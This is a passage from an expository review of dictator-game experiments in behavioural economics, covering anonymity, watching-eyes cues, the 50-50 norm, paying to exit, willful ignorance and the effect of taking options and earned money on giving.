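Hoffman, McCabe and Smith expected giving to rise from each version to the next, as the "social distance" between dictators and other people shrank. They used the term to mean how much reciprocity people believe there is in an interaction. Dictators know the recipient can't repay them, but on this view they bring habits from everyday life, where people often repay kindness.

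Giving rose in the predicted order. But most of the differences between individual versions were not statistically significant, so the evidence for each step is much weaker than for the overall trend.

### The instructions as a rival explanation

Bolton and colleagues suspected that the description of the task mattered more than secrecy. The double-blind instructions differed from Forsythe's in several ways. For example, Forsythe's dictators proposed how to divide money "provisionally allocated" to a pair, whereas the double-blind dictators decided how many notes to put in an envelope. An experimenter has to keep the description the same to find the effect of secrecy alone.

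Bolton and colleagues ran an ordinary and a secret version of the game with students at Penn State. In the ordinary version, the dictator ("Player A") picked one of six cards, which gave the recipient ("Player B") between $0 and $5 out of $10. The experimenter went round the cubicles to pay each dictator, and so knew what they had chosen. In the secret version, dictators put cash into identical unmarked boxes and dropped the boxes in a common bin.

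Secrecy made no significant difference, and the small difference there was went in the wrong direction, with slightly more giving when the experimenter couldn't see. Bolton and colleagues then compared their results with those of the earlier experiments, all of which used $10:

| Experiment | Could the experimenter see? | Dictators | Average gift | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, sellers chosen by chance | Yes | 24 | $2.67 | $3.00 |
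| Forsythe | Yes | 24 | $2.33 | $2.50 |
| Hoffman, quiz winners | Yes | 24 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Hoffman, double-blind 1 | No | 36 | $0.92 | $0 |
| Hoffman, double-blind 2 | No | 41 | $1.05 | $0 |
| Bolton, four treatments combined | In three of the four | 110 | $1.35 | $1.00 |

Dictators gave more in two of the experiments than in the rest, and the less generous group includes experiments with and without secrecy. Bolton and colleagues concluded that the difference came from how the game was described, perhaps together with how people became dictators. As in Bolton and Katok's experiment, some descriptions may create more of an obligation to give than others. Bolton and colleagues admitted they could not say what the descriptions within each group had in common, which makes the explanation hard to test.

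Their result also does not rule out an effect of secrecy in other experiments. About 56 per cent of their dictators gave nothing even when the experimenter could see their choices, so secrecy could not reduce giving by much. The description may already have removed most of the pressure to look generous.

Secrecy also had a limited effect in Bolton and Zwick's ultimatum experiment, where it raised the share of play that followed the selfish prediction from 30 to 46 per cent. Engel's pooled data, which show no clear double-blind effect, also suggest that secrecy matters little, but the experiments compared had very different instructions, so the data can't rule out an effect in particular settings.

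Bolton and colleagues suggested that dictators first decide on a fair share for themselves, which depends on the situation, and leave the rest. This fits the result of another treatment, in which dictators could give only $5 or nothing and 93 per cent gave nothing. Most of those who would otherwise have given $1 to $4 evidently preferred keeping too much to giving too much, which the researchers called the "I'm-no-saint" hypothesis.

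In another treatment, dictators divided ten dollars, one with each of ten recipients. They budgeted for the session as a whole, and 13 of the 25 gave different amounts to different recipients, often with no obvious pattern. Someone who wanted each recipient to think well of them would be unlikely to do this. It makes more sense if they felt obliged to give a certain amount overall.

### What the recipient can see

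Being observed by the recipient may matter more than being observed by the experimenter. In *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, Bohnet and Frey (1999) varied whether the two players could identify each other. First-semester economics students in Zurich divided 13 Swiss francs, about $10, by putting coins in an envelope marked with the recipient's number. The experimenters did not know who had given what.

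In one treatment, the two players stood and looked at each other in silence for a few seconds before the dictator decided. In two others, only the dictator learned who the recipient was. Recipients in both of these held up a number, and in one they also gave their name, home town, planned major and hobbies.

| Who could identify whom | Dictators | Average share given | Gave nothing | Gave exactly half |
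|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39 | 26% | 28% | 25% |
| Dictator saw recipient | 18 | 35% | 11% | 39% |
| Dictator saw and heard about recipient | 25 | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Both saw each other | 18 | 50% | 0% | 71% |

Dictators gave about half on average in both of the last two treatments. Most gave exactly half when the recipient could identify them, but gifts varied widely when the dictator merely knew something about the recipient. Bohnet and Frey argue that Hoffman, McCabe and Smith had confused two effects of reducing social distance. Knowing who the recipient is can arouse sympathy, even with no prospect of reciprocity. Being identifiable makes dictators follow the usual standard of fairness.

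Their anonymous treatment is also evidence that hiding choices from the experimenter does not always reduce giving. Only 28 per cent of these dictators gave nothing, which is much closer to the result in Forsythe's $10 game than to Hoffman's double-blind results. In a reply with the same title, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999) point out that their dictators and recipients were in separate rooms. The Zurich students were together in a classroom, which may have made the recipients seem less remote.

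A recipient who can't identify the dictator may still notice that somebody was mean. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether this matters by keeping some recipients unaware that there had been an experiment. They followed the original double-blind procedure with students at Royal Holloway in London, using ten £1 coins and metal discs of the same size and weight. They picked the recipients at random from British phone directories and posted the money to them.

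Some recipients got the instructions along with any money, so they could see how generous the dictator had been. Others got only the money. The 36 dictators in each treatment knew which kind of recipient they had.

| | Recipient got the instructions | Recipient got no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 58% | 64% |
| Average share given | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Gave 40 or 50% | 4 dictators | 3 dictators |

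The difference in how many gave nothing is not statistically significant (p = 0.63). Over a third of dictators gave money to someone who didn't know where it came from and couldn't judge whether it was generous. Koch and Normann conclude that these dictators had internal motives, which might include concern for the recipient, warm glow, guilt or a wish to think well of themselves.

The experiment provides less evidence about ordinary dictators. Its double-blind procedure may already have stopped people who cared only about their reputation from giving, leaving few dictators whose behaviour could depend on what the recipient knew. Groups of 36 are also too small to rule out a modest effect.

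### Pictures of eyes

If people react automatically to being watched, even a picture of eyes might make them more generous. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, reported that stylised eyes had this effect in an anonymous dictator game. Nettle and colleagues (2013) considered the finding important because the eyes were not very realistic and the participants had been told they were anonymous. The result suggested that people respond automatically to being looked at, which could explain why they give even when they know nobody can identify them.

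Later evidence has been much less favourable. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) combined the existing studies in two meta-analyses. One covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. It found that the cues had no effect on how much people gave, and the other found no effect on whether they gave anything. Northover wrote afterwards that these analyses "aren't the final word" but do justify scepticism.

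In *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined 216 results from 91 articles and found that eye cues had a small effect, of about 0.12 standard deviations. The results covered many kinds of behaviour besides generosity. If the same effect held in the dictator game, it would raise the average gift by about three percentage points, and an experiment would need about 2,300 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

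*No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021) describes a replication with 355 participants, enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as one reported earlier. Eyes did not increase giving in the dictator game, and neither did a public condition, even though participants in it said they felt more observed. In *Watching eyes effect* (2024), Lv, Shen and colleagues asked some dictators to imagine eyes and others to imagine flowers, and found no significant difference in how altruistically the two groups behaved.

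Real recording equipment doesn't necessarily make people more generous either. In *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?*, Kee, Knuth and colleagues (2021) had 91 students at Texas A&M University act as dictators and used a device to record the eye movements of some of them. Although the researchers reminded these students about the device just before the game, they gave no more than the others. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* describes a more public experiment, in which shoppers agreed to appear in a video on the internet. Their gifts were high compared with those in other experiments. Some shoppers gave all the money away, but a noticeable number still kept all of it.

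Eye images may have more effect in other settings. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that the images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) accepts that the effect is "more fragile and transitory" in economic games but defends the field studies, which Northover's meta-analysis did not cover. In the dictator game, though, the effect is either absent or too small to explain much of the giving.

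### Why people who want to look fair give exactly half

A wish to look generous does not by itself explain why so many dictators stop at half, since giving 60 per cent would look more generous still. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, proposed that people care about money, about fairness and about being thought fair. If the dictator gives a share x of the money, the utility function is

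U = F(1 − x, m) + t·G(x − ½).

Here F rises with the share the dictator keeps, 1 − x, and with the dictator's social image, m. G is highest at an equal split and falls smoothly on either side. The weight t measures how much the dictator cares about fairness. Only the dictator knows t, and m is the audience's estimate of it.

If everyone could see the dictator's t, the size of the gift would not affect the dictator's image, and dictators would give just under half, as they do in smooth versions of inequality aversion.

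When the audience can't see t, which is how much a dictator cares about fairness, it has to judge dictators by their gifts. A dictator who cares more about fairness can show it by giving a little more. If the gift is below half, adding a dollar costs any dictator a dollar, but it also reduces an inequality that bothers the fair-minded dictator more. A larger gift is therefore credible evidence of fairness. Each type of dictator has to give more than they otherwise would, so that less fair-minded dictators won't find it worth copying them.

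Dictators can show that they are fair by giving more, but only up to half. Beyond that point, each extra dollar adds to an inequality in the recipient's favour, which a fair-minded dictator dislikes more than a less fair-minded one does. Giving 60 per cent would therefore not prove that someone is especially fair. The most fair-minded dictators would like to set themselves apart, but they can't do so by giving more, so they all give exactly half.

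The cluster at half also creates a gap just below it. The audience credits everyone who splits evenly with the average fairness of that group. Suppose a dictator dividing $20 values this reputation at $3 more than the one they would get by giving slightly less than half. Giving $9 would save $1 but lose $3 worth of reputation. Only a gift of $7 or less could save enough to make up for that loss, so nobody gives $8 or $9.

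The model also predicts that fewer people will split evenly when they care less about their image, as they presumably do when their choices are secret. It is less successful at explaining why many dictators give nothing. Andreoni and Bernheim have to assume that some people don't care about fairness at all or don't care about their image to account for this group.

The model also has many equilibria, because the audience could interpret an unexpected gift in many ways. Andreoni and Bernheim pick one by assuming that the audience attributes such a gift to the type of person who would choose it under the widest range of interpretations. They acknowledge that experiments have cast doubt on assumptions of this kind.

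### When chance can override the dictator

If dictators split evenly to protect their image, they should do so less often when they can blame a small gift on chance. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In each pair, the dictator divided $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators and recipients were and how much each had received.

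Sometimes chance made the decision instead of the dictator. Everyone knew the probability of this, which was 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent, but the audience could not tell whether the dictator or chance had decided in any particular pair. For 30 dictators, chance gave the recipient either nothing or the whole $20, and for another 29 it gave either $1 or $19. In each group the two amounts were equally likely, because in a pilot some dictators had tried to make up for chance favouring one side.

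Dictators chose only after learning that their choice would count, so the probability that chance might have decided instead did not affect the payoffs they were choosing between. Someone who cared only about those payoffs should have given the same amount whatever that probability was. But a dictator concerned with their image could give $1 and let the audience suspect that chance had decided.

The dictators in the $1 version behaved as the model predicts:

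| Gift out of $20 | Dictator always decides | Chance decides 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |

Half of the dictators who split evenly apparently did so only because people would know that the choice was theirs. The rise in $1 gifts is especially telling, because these dictators could have kept the whole $20 but gave up a dollar to make their choice look like chance. In the other version, where chance could leave the recipient with nothing, more dictators gave $0 instead, and nobody gave $1.

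In the pooled data, the shift away from even splits was significant when the probability rose from 0 to 25 per cent, and weaker but still noticeable from 25 to 50 per cent, with no clear further change at 75 per cent. Only seven of the 59 dictators ever responded to a higher probability by raising their gift in a way the model rules out.

These numbers probably overstate the role of image in ordinary dictator games, because Andreoni and Bernheim made the choices public. When nothing could override their choices, 57 per cent of dictators split evenly in one version and 69 per cent in the other, compared with about 17 per cent in Engel's pooled data. But the 34 per cent who still gave half when chance usually determined the outcome may also have cared about their image. Chance never produced an even split, so everyone could tell that a $10 gift was the dictator's own choice.

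Andreoni and Bernheim suggest that the wish to be thought fair may be one source of warm glow. Their model also predicts that some dictators would pay to leave the game if the recipient never found out about it, a behavior other researchers had already observed.

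## Paying to avoid the choice, and choosing not to know

A dictator who gives only to look fair would do better if the recipient never learned that there was any money to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let dictators pay a dollar for that secrecy. The dictators first decided how to divide $10. The experimenters then offered them $9 to leave instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game.

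Nobody who cares only about the final payoffs should accept this offer. A selfish dictator can stay and keep $10. A dictator who cares about the recipient can stay, keep $9 and give $1, which is as good for the dictator as leaving and better for the recipient. Someone who dislikes inequality should also prefer a $9/$1 split to $9/$0. Warm glow can't explain leaving either, because a dictator who leaves gives nothing.

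### Nine dollars to leave

The participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University who had just finished an unrelated paid task, so the recipients had no reason to suspect that they were missing anything. The dictators didn't know about the $9 offer when they chose their gifts, and accepting it didn't let them leave the room any sooner. Even so, 11 of the 40 accepted the offer.

Dana and colleagues then repeated the experiment alongside a private version, in which recipients never learned about the game even if the dictator stayed. Any gift arrived with a note thanking them for their time and calling the money an additional payment.

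| | First experiment | Repeat | Private version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | 40 | 21 | 24 |
| Average planned gift | $2.40 | $2.67 | $1.79 |
| Planned to give something | 68% | 76% | 54% |
| Left with $9 | 28% | 43% | 4% |
| Left after planning to give | 9 of 27 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 13 |

In the two ordinary versions combined, a third of dictators left, including 40 per cent of those who had planned to give something. Recipients would have received $2.49 on average if everyone had stayed, but received about $1.54.

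The private version suggests that dictators left mainly because of what the recipient would otherwise think or expect. Only one dictator in 24 left the private game, in which the recipient knows nothing, and the difference from the repeat experiment is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Dictators might also leave because they don't want to be responsible for the recipient, prefer not to have a choice, or think the experimenter wouldn't make the offer unless some people were meant to take it, but these reasons apply equally in the private game.

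Dana and colleagues describe this motive with a formula adapted from work by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg. If e is the gift that the dictator thinks the recipient expects, then

U = E − x − a·|e − x|,

where a is how much the dictator minds giving a different amount from the one expected. Suppose the dictator has $10 and thinks the recipient expects $5. Leaving reduces the expected gift to zero, so it is worth 9 to any dictator.

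| a | Keep $10 | Give $5 | Leave with $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |

The dictator in the top row keeps everything and stays. The one in the middle row would keep everything if they had to play, but would rather pay a dollar to avoid the recipient's disappointment. Of the 18 dictators who had planned to give nothing, three left. The dictator in the bottom row would give half, but would also rather leave.

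But the formula predicts that more people would leave than did. Anyone who gave more than $1 purely to meet expectations should have taken the $9, but 26 of the 43 givers in the ordinary versions stayed. Some of them probably cared about the recipient. Others may have been reluctant to reverse their decision. In the private version, more than half of the dictators gave money to someone who would never know it was a gift, and none of them left.

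### People who stay away

Tomas Broberg, Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2007) measured how much people would pay to leave, which a fixed offer of $9 can't show. They asked dictators for the smallest payment they would accept instead of playing. The average was 82 per cent of the endowment, so dictators would have given up 18 per cent of the money on average, compared with the tenth they would lose by accepting $9.

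Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber (2012) studied who stays away when people can choose whether to play. Dictators gave less overall when they could avoid the game, because many people who would have shared the money chose not to enter. Paying people more to enter mainly attracted those who shared little. The ordinary game therefore includes many givers who would stay away if they could.

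People are less inclined to avoid a decision about sharing with someone who has been kind to them. In an experiment by Malmendier, Vera te Velde and Weber, which Regner (2016) describes in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, about 30 per cent of participants avoided the decision in this situation, compared with 50 per cent in a neutral version.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) looked for the same behaviour outside the laboratory, in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. They sent fundraisers from door to door, but first left some households a flyer announcing the time of the visit. People who enjoy giving should then stay at home, while people who give only because they find it hard to refuse should go out or ignore the bell. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When the flyer had a box to tick to decline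 the visit, donations fell by 28 to 42 per cent, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. The researchers estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was local, and $1.40 if it was from another state.

People probably feel more pressure to give on the doorstep, where the fundraiser can see who refuses, than in an anonymous dictator game. But in both cases, some people who give when asked would have preferred not to be asked.

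### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) made dictators play but let them avoid finding out how their choice would affect the recipient. In the version where dictators could see both payoffs, option A paid them $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Seventy-four per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more.

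In the hidden version, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but the recipient's payoffs could be either way round, with equal probability:

| | Interests conflict (dictator / recipient) | Interests agree (dictator / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

Dictators could click a button, for free, to find out which column applied. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44 per cent did not click, and that 86 per cent of them took the $6. Of those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 25 per cent took the $6.

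A dictator who chose the even split in the open version should also have clicked to see the recipient's payoffs in the hidden one. Choosing A without looking pays the dictator $6 and the recipient $3 on average. Looking, and then choosing whichever option gives the recipient $5, pays the dictator $5.50 on average and the recipient $5. Looking therefore costs the dictator 50 cents and gives the recipient $2 more, the same rate as giving up $1 to provide $4. If people cared only about payoffs, dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's would have chosen the even split about as often in the hidden version as in the open one, but they chose it half as often.

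However, people may have left the button alone because clicking took a little effort and delayed the end of the task. Not clicking was also a form of inaction, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, removed these differences by requiring dictators to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. Opening either folder took the same effort, and the procedure was double-blind.

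| | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose $5/$5, open version | 74% | 78% |
| Chose $5/$5, hidden version with conflicting interests | 37% | 22% |
| Chose not to look | 44% | 53% |

Even splits also fell significantly in the second experiment (p = 0.028), although only 54 students took part and half of them were recipients.

### Sharing or blurring responsibility

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested two versions in which dictators knew all the payoffs but could avoid clear responsibility for the outcome. In one, two dictators decided for the same recipient. If both chose the selfish option, they got $6 each and the recipient got $1. Either dictator could guarantee $5 for all three by choosing the equal option, so a selfish choice affected the outcome only if the other dictator made it too.

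In the other version, if the dictator didn't choose within about four seconds, a computer cut them off and picked one of the two outcomes at random. A recipient who got $1 couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it. Four seconds should be enough to choose between two known options, but the computer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators. Regner reports that selfish choices were more common in both versions than in the open game.

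Regner ran similar versions in Germany, but the dictator's choice counted only if the recipient had first trusted the dictator to decide, instead of taking a safe payoff of 2 each. The selfish option still paid the dictator 6 and the recipient 1, and the equal option paid them 5 each.

| Version | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| Open | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Two people share the decision | 9 of 20 (45%) |
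| Timer, among those who chose in time | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Computer overrides half of all choices | 6 of 16 (38%) |

In the open version without trust, a third of dictators were selfish. Being trusted seems to make people fairer, but many still take advantage of an excuse. The contrast was smaller when participants swapped roles and played again, because 3 of 16 were then selfish in the open version. Regner also describes an experiment by Joël van der Weele and others in which the timer had no effect on people who had been trusted with money, so whether trusted people take advantage of an excuse may depend on the details of the game.

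Dictators can also hide how much money they had to begin with. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner tested this with 701 readers of the German newspaper *Die Welt*, in a study that Spiekermann summarises. Dictators had either €1,000 or €3,000, and the researchers paid one randomly chosen pair. The share of dictators who said they would give exactly €500 out of €3,000 rose from 2.6 per cent when recipients would learn the original sum to 7.6 per cent when they wouldn't. A gift of €500 would look like an even split of €1,000, so these dictators were apparently pretending to have the smaller sum. This fits Engel's finding that dictators give less when the design can conceal their choice.

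### How common chosen ignorance is

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of research on hidden payoffs, covering 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants. On average, 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* reports that 55 per cent chose altruistically with the information and 39 per cent did when they could avoid it. This is a much smaller drop than in the original experiment, where the rate halved.

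*Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 studies that used the original game. Altogether, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 per cent) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the rate that Dana, Weber and Kuang had found. But the rates in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. Researchers have replicated the behaviour with online participants, with charities as recipients and in several cultures, though some studies, including one in Norway, found no effect.

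Small changes to the design can greatly affect how many people choose not to know. In a 2014 experiment by Zachary Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when they would see the payoffs unless they opted out. In a later experiment, putting the decision to look on a separate screen also reduced ignorance substantially, but Grossman's earlier data showed almost no difference between one screen and two. People also avoid information more often under time pressure, and much less often after the experimenter asks what they think other participants will do.

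### Pressure, self-image or inattention

The exit experiments are the best evidence that some people give reluctantly, because of what others will think or expect. Almost nobody left the private game, although a dictator who wanted only to avoid an uncomfortable decision, or to avoid feeling selfish, would have had similar reasons to leave it. Pretending to have a smaller endowment also makes sense only if the dictator cares what the recipient believes.

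Leaving payoffs hidden is harder to explain as concern for what others think. In Larson and Capra's experiment, neither the recipient nor the experimenter could tell whether a dictator had looked. A dictator who wanted the $6 could have looked and taken it without appearing any worse to anyone else. Not looking mainly protected the dictator's own peace of mind. The timer provides similar evidence. Someone worried only about the recipient's opinion could choose the selfish option at once, since the recipient might blame the computer. Waiting risks getting the equal outcome, but it lets dictators feel that they didn't choose to be selfish. Some of the people who ran out of time may just have been slow, though.

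An experiment by James Konow, also described by Spiekermann, suggests that people adjust their idea of fairness to suit themselves. Dictators and recipients stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the dictators earned more per envelope for no good reason. On average, dictators kept 59 per cent of the joint earnings. They then divided money between two strangers in the same positions and still favoured the better-paid stranger, though they had nothing to gain. People who had not first divided money between themselves and a recipient split the strangers' money evenly. The dictators may have convinced themselves that higher pay deserved a larger share, although some may just have sympathised with the stranger whose position matched their own.

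The main rival explanation for chosen ignorance is inattention. According to Scientific American, people who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than people who were given the information. If people failed to look purely by accident, the two groups would be equally altruistic. Combined with the averages above, the gap implies that about 62 per cent of those who looked made the altruistic choice, and that roughly 45 per cent of those who didn't look would have done so if they had been told.

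This comparison rules out pure accident, but it doesn't prove that people were looking for an excuse. Selfish people have no use for the information, so they would skip it anyway. If some fair-minded people also missed the button through carelessness, the two groups together could produce both the seven-point gap and the overall drop in altruism. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable part of the ignorance.

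Other results are harder to explain by carelessness. Some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money. Participants who would otherwise leave the payoffs hidden readily reveal them when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse, so they must have noticed the option to reveal. The effect of defaults fits both carelessness and excuse-seeking, since a careless person leaves the default alone, and someone who wants an excuse may find it more convincing if they never actively chose ignorance.

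These motives can also coexist in one person. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) treats susceptibility to such excuses as the result of both concern for others and concern for social image. Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest, more charitably, that some dictators sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. These dictators are sincere when they act fairly in the open game, though their view of how much they are obliged to find out is convenient for them.

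## What happens when dictators can take, or when the money was earned

In the ordinary dictator game, the most selfish choice is to give nothing. Some experimenters have added a taking option, which lets the dictator take money from the recipient's own endowment. If dictators give because they prefer the resulting split, adding this option shouldn't stop them from giving.

Suppose the dictator has $10, the recipient has $5, and the dictator can give up to $5. A dictator who gives $2 ends up with $8 and leaves the recipient with $7, so they must prefer $8/$7 to the $10/$5 from giving nothing. Now the experimenter also lets them take $1, which would produce $11/$4. Both earlier outcomes are still available and the dictator has no reason to rank them differently, so they should not switch from giving $2 to giving nothing.

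Dictators who gave money could still switch to taking the dollar, but only if their preferences were rather odd. The theories of altruism and inequality aversion assume that a compromise between two outcomes is at least as good as the worse of the two. Suppose a dictator chose $8/$7 over $10/$5 when taking wasn't allowed. If she preferred $11/$4 to $8/$7, she would also have to like $10/$5, which lies between those two outcomes, at least as much as $8/$7, and that would contradict her earlier choice. Under these theories, a taking option should therefore make selfish dictators richer and leave the number of givers unchanged. The same is true of warm glow if only money handed over counts as giving.

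Nicholas Bardsley tested this prediction in experiments he circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. In the treatment closest to the example, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. They were less willing to give than dictators who could not take.

### List's four treatments

List ran a larger test with students at the University of Maryland in 2005, using instructions similar to Forsythe's. Each player got $5, and the dictator got another $5. In the baseline, dictators could give up to $5. A second group could also take exactly $1, and a third could take any amount up to $5. In the last treatment, both players earned their money before the dictator decided.

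| Treatment | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0 |
| Could take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0 |

A negative transfer means the dictator took money. The average in the second row is uncertain because *Dictator giving and taking* (Drouvelis, 2023) reports it as $0.09 instead. Both papers report the same share of givers, which fell by half when List added a single option.

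Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no such fall. As in the ordinary game, anyone with a β above 0.5 should equalise the payoffs. Here that means giving $2.50, whether or not they can take. Everyone with a lower β should take as much as the rules allow. The formula therefore gets the selfish dictators' response roughly right but can't explain why the generous ones disappeared.

Random mistakes don't explain it either. The baseline offered eleven choices, from $0 to $5 in steps of 50 cents, and ten of them were gifts. Someone choosing at random would give something 91 per cent of the time in the baseline and 83 per cent with the extra option.

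Even so, most dictators were not as selfish as they could have been. When they could take up to $5, at least half took $4 or more, but at least half left the recipient with something. List suggests that taking has a moral cost. If that cost is fixed, people take when they would gain more than the cost. Nearly twice as many dictators took $5 when that was the limit as took $1 when that was the limit, which suggests that for many people the cost is between $1 and $5.

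Moral reluctance to take doesn't explain the drop in giving, though, since givers weren't taking in the first place. List argues that dictators feel a separate moral reluctance to give nothing, and that its strength depends on the other options. In the baseline, giving nothing is the most selfish choice. When taking is allowed, a dictator can give nothing and still show some restraint. List compares this to how shoppers' choices change when a shop adds a product.

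### How well the result replicates

Drouvelis repeated the first three treatments with 165 dictators at the University of Botswana, using 10 pula (a little under $1) in place of each $5. Relative to the minimum wage, the stakes were somewhat higher than in Maryland. With no taking option, 92 per cent of dictators gave something, and they gave 45 per cent of the 10 pula on average. When they could take 1 pula, 64 per cent gave something and the average fell to 27 per cent. When they could take all 10, the share of givers stayed at 64 per cent but the average fell to 13 per cent.

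In the 1-pula treatment, the share of dictators who gave exactly nothing rose from about 8 per cent to just over a quarter. If people have a fixed ranking of the outcomes, adding an option can draw them to that option, but it shouldn't make an old option more popular. The rise is therefore a problem for any such ranking, even one that breaks the rule about compromises. In the 10-pula treatment, the share who gave nothing stayed at about 8 per cent.

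Drouvelis suggests that Botswanan students may be more generous because of *botho*, a Tswana ideal of treating the wider community as an extended family. The experiment didn't measure how strongly the students held this ideal, so the explanation is a guess.

*Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) reports an online experiment with Danish adults aged 21 and over. The sample was close to representative of that population in age, education and gender. The dictator started with 200 kroner and the recipient with 100 (together about $50). *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) reports a similar game played by students at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Dictators started with 375 units, worth €15, and recipients with 125.

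| Experiment | Most a dictator could take | Gave something, no taking option | Gave something, taking option |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, United States | $1 of $5 | 71% | 35% |
| List, United States | $5 of $5 | 71% | 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, Denmark | 100 of 100 kroner | 74% | 34% |
| Drouvelis, Botswana | 1 of 10 pula | 92% | 64% |
| Drouvelis, Botswana | 10 of 10 pula | 92% | 64% |
| Abraham and Krčál, Czech Republic | 75 of 125 units | 64% | 42% |

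Giving fell every time, although the Czech drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Giving nearly disappeared in List's $5 treatment, but that looks unusual. Elsewhere, between a third and two-thirds of dictators still gave something when they could have taken instead. In Denmark, the size of the drop didn't differ significantly by gender, age or education.

The pooled data are less clear. Engel found no significant effect of taking options. Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this to the way Engel coded them, and found a large and significant negative effect when they replicated the analysis. But in one of Grech and colleagues' regressions on their corrected data, the estimated reduction is 6.5 percentage points and not significant. The experiments in the table are better evidence because they change only the dictator's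 options, while these regressions compare experiments that differ in many other ways.

### Whose money is it?

Dictators may be unsure who owns money that an experimenter has handed out. Cappelen and colleagues considered whether the option to take affects this judgement. Dictators who can only give might think that both players have an equal claim to the money, while those who can also take might conclude that all of it is theirs to do with as they like.

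To test this, they had some participants earn the money first. Each participant counted the orange cells in a series of grids and got 150 kroner for twelve correct answers within five minutes. Both players had done the same work for the same pay, so they clearly had equal claims to the 300 kroner. The pair then played the game as before, with 200 kroner provisionally assigned to the dictator and 100 to the recipient.

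If the taking option reduced giving by settling doubts about ownership in the dictator's favour, it should have had less effect on these dictators, who had little reason for doubt. In fact, the share who gave something fell from 71 to 36 per cent, almost the same drop as with unearned money. Average transfers were also very similar:

| | Giving only | Taking option |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned money | 29 kroner | −21 kroner |
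| Earned money | 31 kroner | −24 kroner |

This is good evidence against the ownership explanation. Dictators could still infer something else from a taking option, such as how much generosity other people expect of them. Abraham and Krčál asked dictators what they thought the recipient expected. The average answer was a gift of 25 units without a taking option and a loss of 17 units with one (p < 0.001 for the difference). Since dictators answered after making their own choice, some may have adjusted their answers to justify it.

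Abraham and Krčál also tried to make the game less artificial by letting recipients decide whether to enter it. If a recipient stayed out, both players kept their starting money. When dictators could take, the share who gave something fell from 50 to 43 per cent (p = 0.366). This drop was smaller than the one when recipients had no choice about entering, but not significantly so. Nearly all of the difference arose because, without a taking option, fewer dictators gave to recipients who had chosen to enter.

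### Money that people have worked for

Ownership matters when people have earned different amounts. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators divide money they had earned, and found them more selfish than dictators in earlier studies. When the dictators were also completely anonymous, 95 per cent gave nothing, compared with about 60 per cent in Hoffman, McCabe and Smith's anonymous game with unearned money.

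The entitlement explanation for these results is that people think money belongs to whoever earned it. Dictators in the ordinary game did nothing to earn their endowment, so they feel the recipient has some claim to it. If they worked for the money, they no longer feel this way. Hoffman's quiz winners, who gave about half as much as sellers chosen by chance, also fit this explanation.

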